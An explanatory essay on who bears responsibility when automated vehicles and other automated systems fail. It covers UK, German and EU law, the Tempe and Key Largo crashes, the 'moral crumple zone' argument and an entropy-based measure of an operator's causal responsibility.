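The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, a person who sits where they could control an authorised self-driving car while it drives itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence. The immunity covers only the way the car drives, so a user who is drunk or has no licence can still be prosecuted.

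Each self-driving car has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or individual that takes responsibility for how the car drives. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, proposes that this entity show it has the money to pay penalties and redress orders.

The user's immunity changes with each stage of a handover:

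| Stage | Who controls the car | Who answers for a driving offence |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives and has made no transition demand | The car | Not the user |
| The car has made a demand and the transition period is running | The car | Not the user |
| The period has ended and the user has not taken over | The car | The user, unless the car failed to deal safely with the missed takeover |
| The user has taken over | The user | The user, unless the offence results from what the car did earlier and the user then drove as well as one could expect |

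In the third row, the user is responsible for a car that somebody else's software is still driving. If the period were 10 seconds and a user needed 12 to take over, the user would lose the immunity for the last two. The exception limits this responsibility, because a car that swerves into a cyclist while it stops has presumably failed to deal safely with the missed takeover. That seems to leave the user responsible mainly for offences that occur while the car behaves as authorised, such as stopping where stopping is illegal.

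The immunity ends only if the car issued its demand in the way its authorisation requires. The rules must make demands perceptible, as far as is reasonably practicable, to anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, so a demand that a deaf user could not perceive might not count.

The Act also divides the burden of proof. Users who claim immunity must prove that they were in charge and that the transition period had not ended. Users who rely on the car's failure to deal with a missed takeover need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In both cases, the outcome depends on the car's records. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that establishing whether the system or a person was controlling the vehicle is fundamental to liability investigations.

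If the car fails without detecting the failure, it issues no demand to take over, and the user keeps the immunity. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive safely without anyone watching it. The user may therefore look away from the road, and the law doesn't punish them for missing the failure.

When nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* gives the example of a delivery van with mud on a sensor. The self-driving entity is responsible for the driving system, but making sure the van was fit to set off looks more like the operator's job.

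These parts of the Act are not yet in force. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Rules on permits for automated passenger services have applied since 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The length of the transition period, which determines when the user becomes liable, has not yet been decided. The Act sets no figure, and the Department for Transport asked in its call for evidence whether it should adopt a minimum like the ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157. The department's draft safety principles (*Automated vehicles*, 2026) leave handovers to the wider framework, and techUK expects the remaining consultation on that framework around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*,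 2026).

### Germany and the EU

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has covered cars that hand control back to a driver. Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must do so when the car prompts them, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the automated driving feature no longer exist.

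German law can require a driver to take over without a demand from the car when the need should be obvious, a duty the British Act does not impose. If a car drives into a violent hailstorm without asking the driver to take over, a German driver may be at fault for not doing so, while a British user-in-charge would keep their immunity. The German rule gives the driver a reason to act when the car fails to detect a problem, but it is harder to apply because a court has to decide what should have been obvious to someone the law allowed to read email.

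Victims can claim compensation before that decision is made. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even when not at fault, and the driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. The law raises the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million when an automated function caused the harm. It also requires the car to record the time and place whenever control changes between driver and system.

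A 2021 amendment extended the law to cars that need no driver, which operate in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor has to assess manoeuvres that the car proposes, switch off the driving function when the car signals that this is needed, and contact the passengers if the car has stopped in a minimal risk condition. If an approved manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must stop safely instead of carrying it out. The supervisor is therefore responsible for only a few decisions, most of which begin with a signal from the car.

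The EU AI Act regulates whether a person can take control, but it does not settle who pays for any harm afterwards. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a power grid. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override the output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

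These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI moved them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Cars and aircraft fall largely outside Article 14 because they have their own approval laws.

Article 14 requires only that detection be possible. In simulators, pilots missed about a third of off-nominal events, though they could have detected all of them. A provider could comply by supplying a clear display and a stop button, and an overseer could still miss the anomaly and be blamed.

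### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The NTSB found from the car's data that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The system classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. By 1.2 seconds before the impact the system had detected the danger, but Uber had programmed it to wait one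 second before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit her at about 39 mph.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

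The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing its risks poorly, cutting the crew from two people to one in late 2017, and rarely checking its recordings of operators for signs of complacency. Uber disabled the Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's impairment, where she crossed, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

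Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages and only listening to the show.

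Vasquez was legally responsible because she had authority to brake at any moment. But Uber controlled almost everything that made her lapse likely and its consequences fatal, including the one-second delay and the missing second operator.

### Key Largo, 2019

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, so he had to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it while his foot pressed the accelerator. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV with a young couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

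McGee settled with the victims, and Tesla went to trial. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he overrode the car's automatic braking by pressing the accelerator and no car of the time would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot outside its operational design domain and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

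The Miami jury accepted that a manufacturer can be responsible for making a driver's error easier to commit, even when the driver is mostly at fault. A single verdict doesn't establish a rule, and two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot crash cases in 2023.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the worry behind the Tempe prosecution in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that a person in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation. She drew on the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where much of the public blame fell on operators who had confusing information about what their machines were doing.

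One good objection to Elish's argument is that it can excuse real negligence. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, so she was not a skilled operator misled by an opaque machine. The argument still holds as a claim about proportion, because a person can deserve some blame and still receive too much.

It is also hard to tell from a few famous accidents how often this happens, and experimental results are mixed. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed a human driver more than an automated car when they read descriptions of crashes in which the two shared control and both made a mistake. But when Hohenstein and Jung (2020) studied text conversations that went badly, people shifted some blame from their conversation partner to the software that had suggested replies, which made the software the crumple zone. Both studies measured ordinary people's judgements, whereas courts work with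 evidence and legal duties.

A third objection is that blame is useful because operators who expect to answer for a crash have a reason to stay attentive. This works for phone use, which operators can choose to avoid, but it can do little about the loss of attention that Bainbridge described.

### Measuring a person's share

Measuring how much a person contributed would make arguments about proportion easier. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes such a measure. It separates role responsibility, the duties assigned to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to what happens. An operator with full authority may still make little difference to the outcome.

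Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable. If *X* is the operator's choice and each option *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A choice that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that is certain has an entropy of 0. If *Y* is the machine's output, *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains about the operator's choice once the output is known. When the operator has the final say, causal responsibility is

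Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

The operator's responsibility can be measured as the share of the variation in their choices that the machine's output doesn't account for. Suppose a machine recommends "stop" half the time and "go" half the time, and the operator follows 90 per cent of recommendations of each kind. The entropy of the operator's choices, *H*(*X*), is then 1 bit. Their entropy given the machine's output, *H*(*X*|*Y*), is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits, so the operator's responsibility is about 47 per cent.

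| Share of recommendations that the operator follows | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% |

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not and leaves the decision to fire to a person. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the machine is. The person's responsibility fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and it was close to zero when the machine was three times as good. The results were the same whether the operator had to approve an attack or could only stop it. Policies that require a person "in the loop" may therefore give that person a duty but almost no influence on the outcome.

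The score rose when the operator and the machine's designers weighed errors differently, for instance if the operator thought hitting a civilian was much worse than the designers did. With a machine three times as good, a large difference of this kind raised the operator's share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, because a rational operator then relies less on the machine's advice.

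The measure has weaknesses as a guide to blame. It counts any independent variation, good or bad, so an operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100 per cent, as the last row of the table implies. It also averages over all decisions. Suppose a machine recommends stopping in 100 cases out of 10,000, and the operator follows it every time except once, to prevent a disaster. That operator would score about 2 per cent. Off-nominal events are rare, so an average hides the cases in which people matter most.

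Douer and Meyer state that their model assumes a stable system with known probabilities and leaves out time. It therefore doesn't cover unanticipated events, whose probabilities are unknown, or show how a driver's share of responsibility differs between having one second to act and having ten.

### A dairy's control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) compared the measure with people's judgements at a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month a sensor short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

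Each tank runs empty about 4.8 times a day, which adds up to nearly 3,900 true alerts a month for each false one. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank held milk about 90 per cent of the time. But when an operator thinks a tank is full despite an alert, there is still a 99.8 per cent chance that it is empty.

The operator can leave the room for 15 minutes to check the tank, which delays production and costs about 750 shekels if the tank is empty. A wrong flush costs about 5,040 shekels. When the operator doubts the alert, checking costs about 748 shekels on average, while flushing costs about 11. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. Under that policy, the machine's output fully determines the operator's choice, so the operator's causal responsibility is zero.

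The researchers described three incidents to five employees: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the finance chief. In one incident, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator assigned the operator in the incident little responsibility. The other four assigned much more, and the supervisor assigned full responsibility. When the loss was smaller and the alert more plausible, the supervisor and both managers assigned the operator only part of the responsibility. In another incident, an operator doubted an alert that turned out to be correct, and checking it cost 750 shekels. Most of the five approved of the check, but three still held the operator responsible for the delay.

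An operator at this factory can therefore be blamed both for trusting the machine and for checking it. The study had five respondents, so it can't show how common such judgements are, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal.

The managers' view also has some merit. They thought the operator should have called the supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. The model allows only two responses, flushing or a 15-minute inspection. Adding a call as a third would barely change the calculation, because at 50 shekels a minute, a call about a doubtful alert would have to delay production by less than about 14 seconds to pay for itself. A stronger objection is that a full tank normally lasts four hours, so an operator who knew that somebody had filled it 30 minutes earlier would have had far better evidence than a memory that is right 90 per cent of the time.

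The managers may also have been answering a different question. An older measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss, applies to a single past event. Under it, a person's responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's action to decide the outcome. The milk would have survived if the operator had not pressed the button, so *N* is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 100 per cent. The faulty sensor gets 100 per cent for the same reason. The operator is fully responsible for this event, despite having no responsibility for how such events turn out on average. Courts mostly ask about the single event, but a designer deciding what job to give the operator should care more about the average.

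### Three positions and an event nobody anticipated

The three main views on who should be responsible give similar answers when a driver looks at a phone or a manufacturer ignores a known fault. They differ more on events that nobody anticipated.

Suppose a car with a Level 3 feature is in slow motorway traffic while its driver reads email. The lorry in front has mirror-finished doors, and the car's sensors register the reflection as open road. The car issues no transition demand, speeds up and hits the lorry, injuring someone inside. No engineer or regulator had considered such doors.

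**The operator is held responsible by default.** Alexander and colleagues point out that civil aviation and most armed forces assume one person is in charge of any situation, so everyone knows whom to ask. The rule also works quite well for a Level 2 car in the mirrored doors case, since an event that surprised every engineer may be obvious to a driver who is watching the road. It works badly at Level 3, where the driver was allowed to look away and received no warning.

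Alexander and colleagues also warn that a single responsible operator tends to become the "one site of blame", which they consider a poor approach to safety. If investigators blame only the driver, faults in the sensors go unfixed. In slower events, such as the loss of all hydraulics on United flight 232, it makes sense to give the crew the duty to act, but it would be unfair to demand that they succeed.

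**The manufacturer is responsible while the machine drives.** Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues note in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems* that Volvo and Mercedes-Benz have said they may be responsible for their autonomous cars. Only the manufacturer can correct the whole fleet, and the driver of the mirrored-door car did nothing wrong.

If a manufacturer's responsibility ends when its system hands control to the driver, the manufacturer benefits from handing over early. In 2022 NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency or road maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact on average. That doesn't show an intention to avoid blame, since a system may give up control because it can no longer handle the situation. Even so, a rule that ends responsibility at the handover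 needs a minimum transition period, or something like NHTSA's practice of collecting reports on any crash within 30 seconds of the automation being in use.

A manufacturer may also escape liability for an unforeseeable event. If the victim has to prove negligence, the manufacturer can reply that it took every reasonable precaution. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of negligence. But a manufacturer can still avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence.

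**Responsibility is shared.** The Miami jury took this approach, and it fits most real crashes better than the other two because several people usually contributed. But nobody has a method for setting the percentages. The ResQu measure can't supply them, because it describes a stable system over many decisions. In the mirrored doors case, if neither the driver nor the manufacturer was at fault, there is no fault to divide and the injured person gets nothing.

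When an accident results from an event nobody could have foreseen, it is better to compensate the victim first and argue about blame later. In Britain, a 2018 Act makes insurers pay first when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany, the keeper of the car is liable even without fault, which has much the same effect. A British claim still depends on showing that the car was driving itself, but neither system makes the injured person prove fault. Both spread the cost of unforeseeable events over everyone who buys insurance, which is reasonable because nobody could have prevented them.

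Few events are as hard to foresee as the mirrored doors in this example. Engineers call an event unanticipated when designers prepared no response to it, but courts usually ask whether a careful designer would have prepared one. Uber's software had no response to a person crossing the road away from a marked crossing, so Herzberg's presence was unanticipated in the engineering sense, but city drivers know that people do this. What a careful designer would prepare for also changes with time. After the first crash, the manufacturer knows about mirrored doors, so it can no longer claim that a similar crash a year later was unforeseeable.
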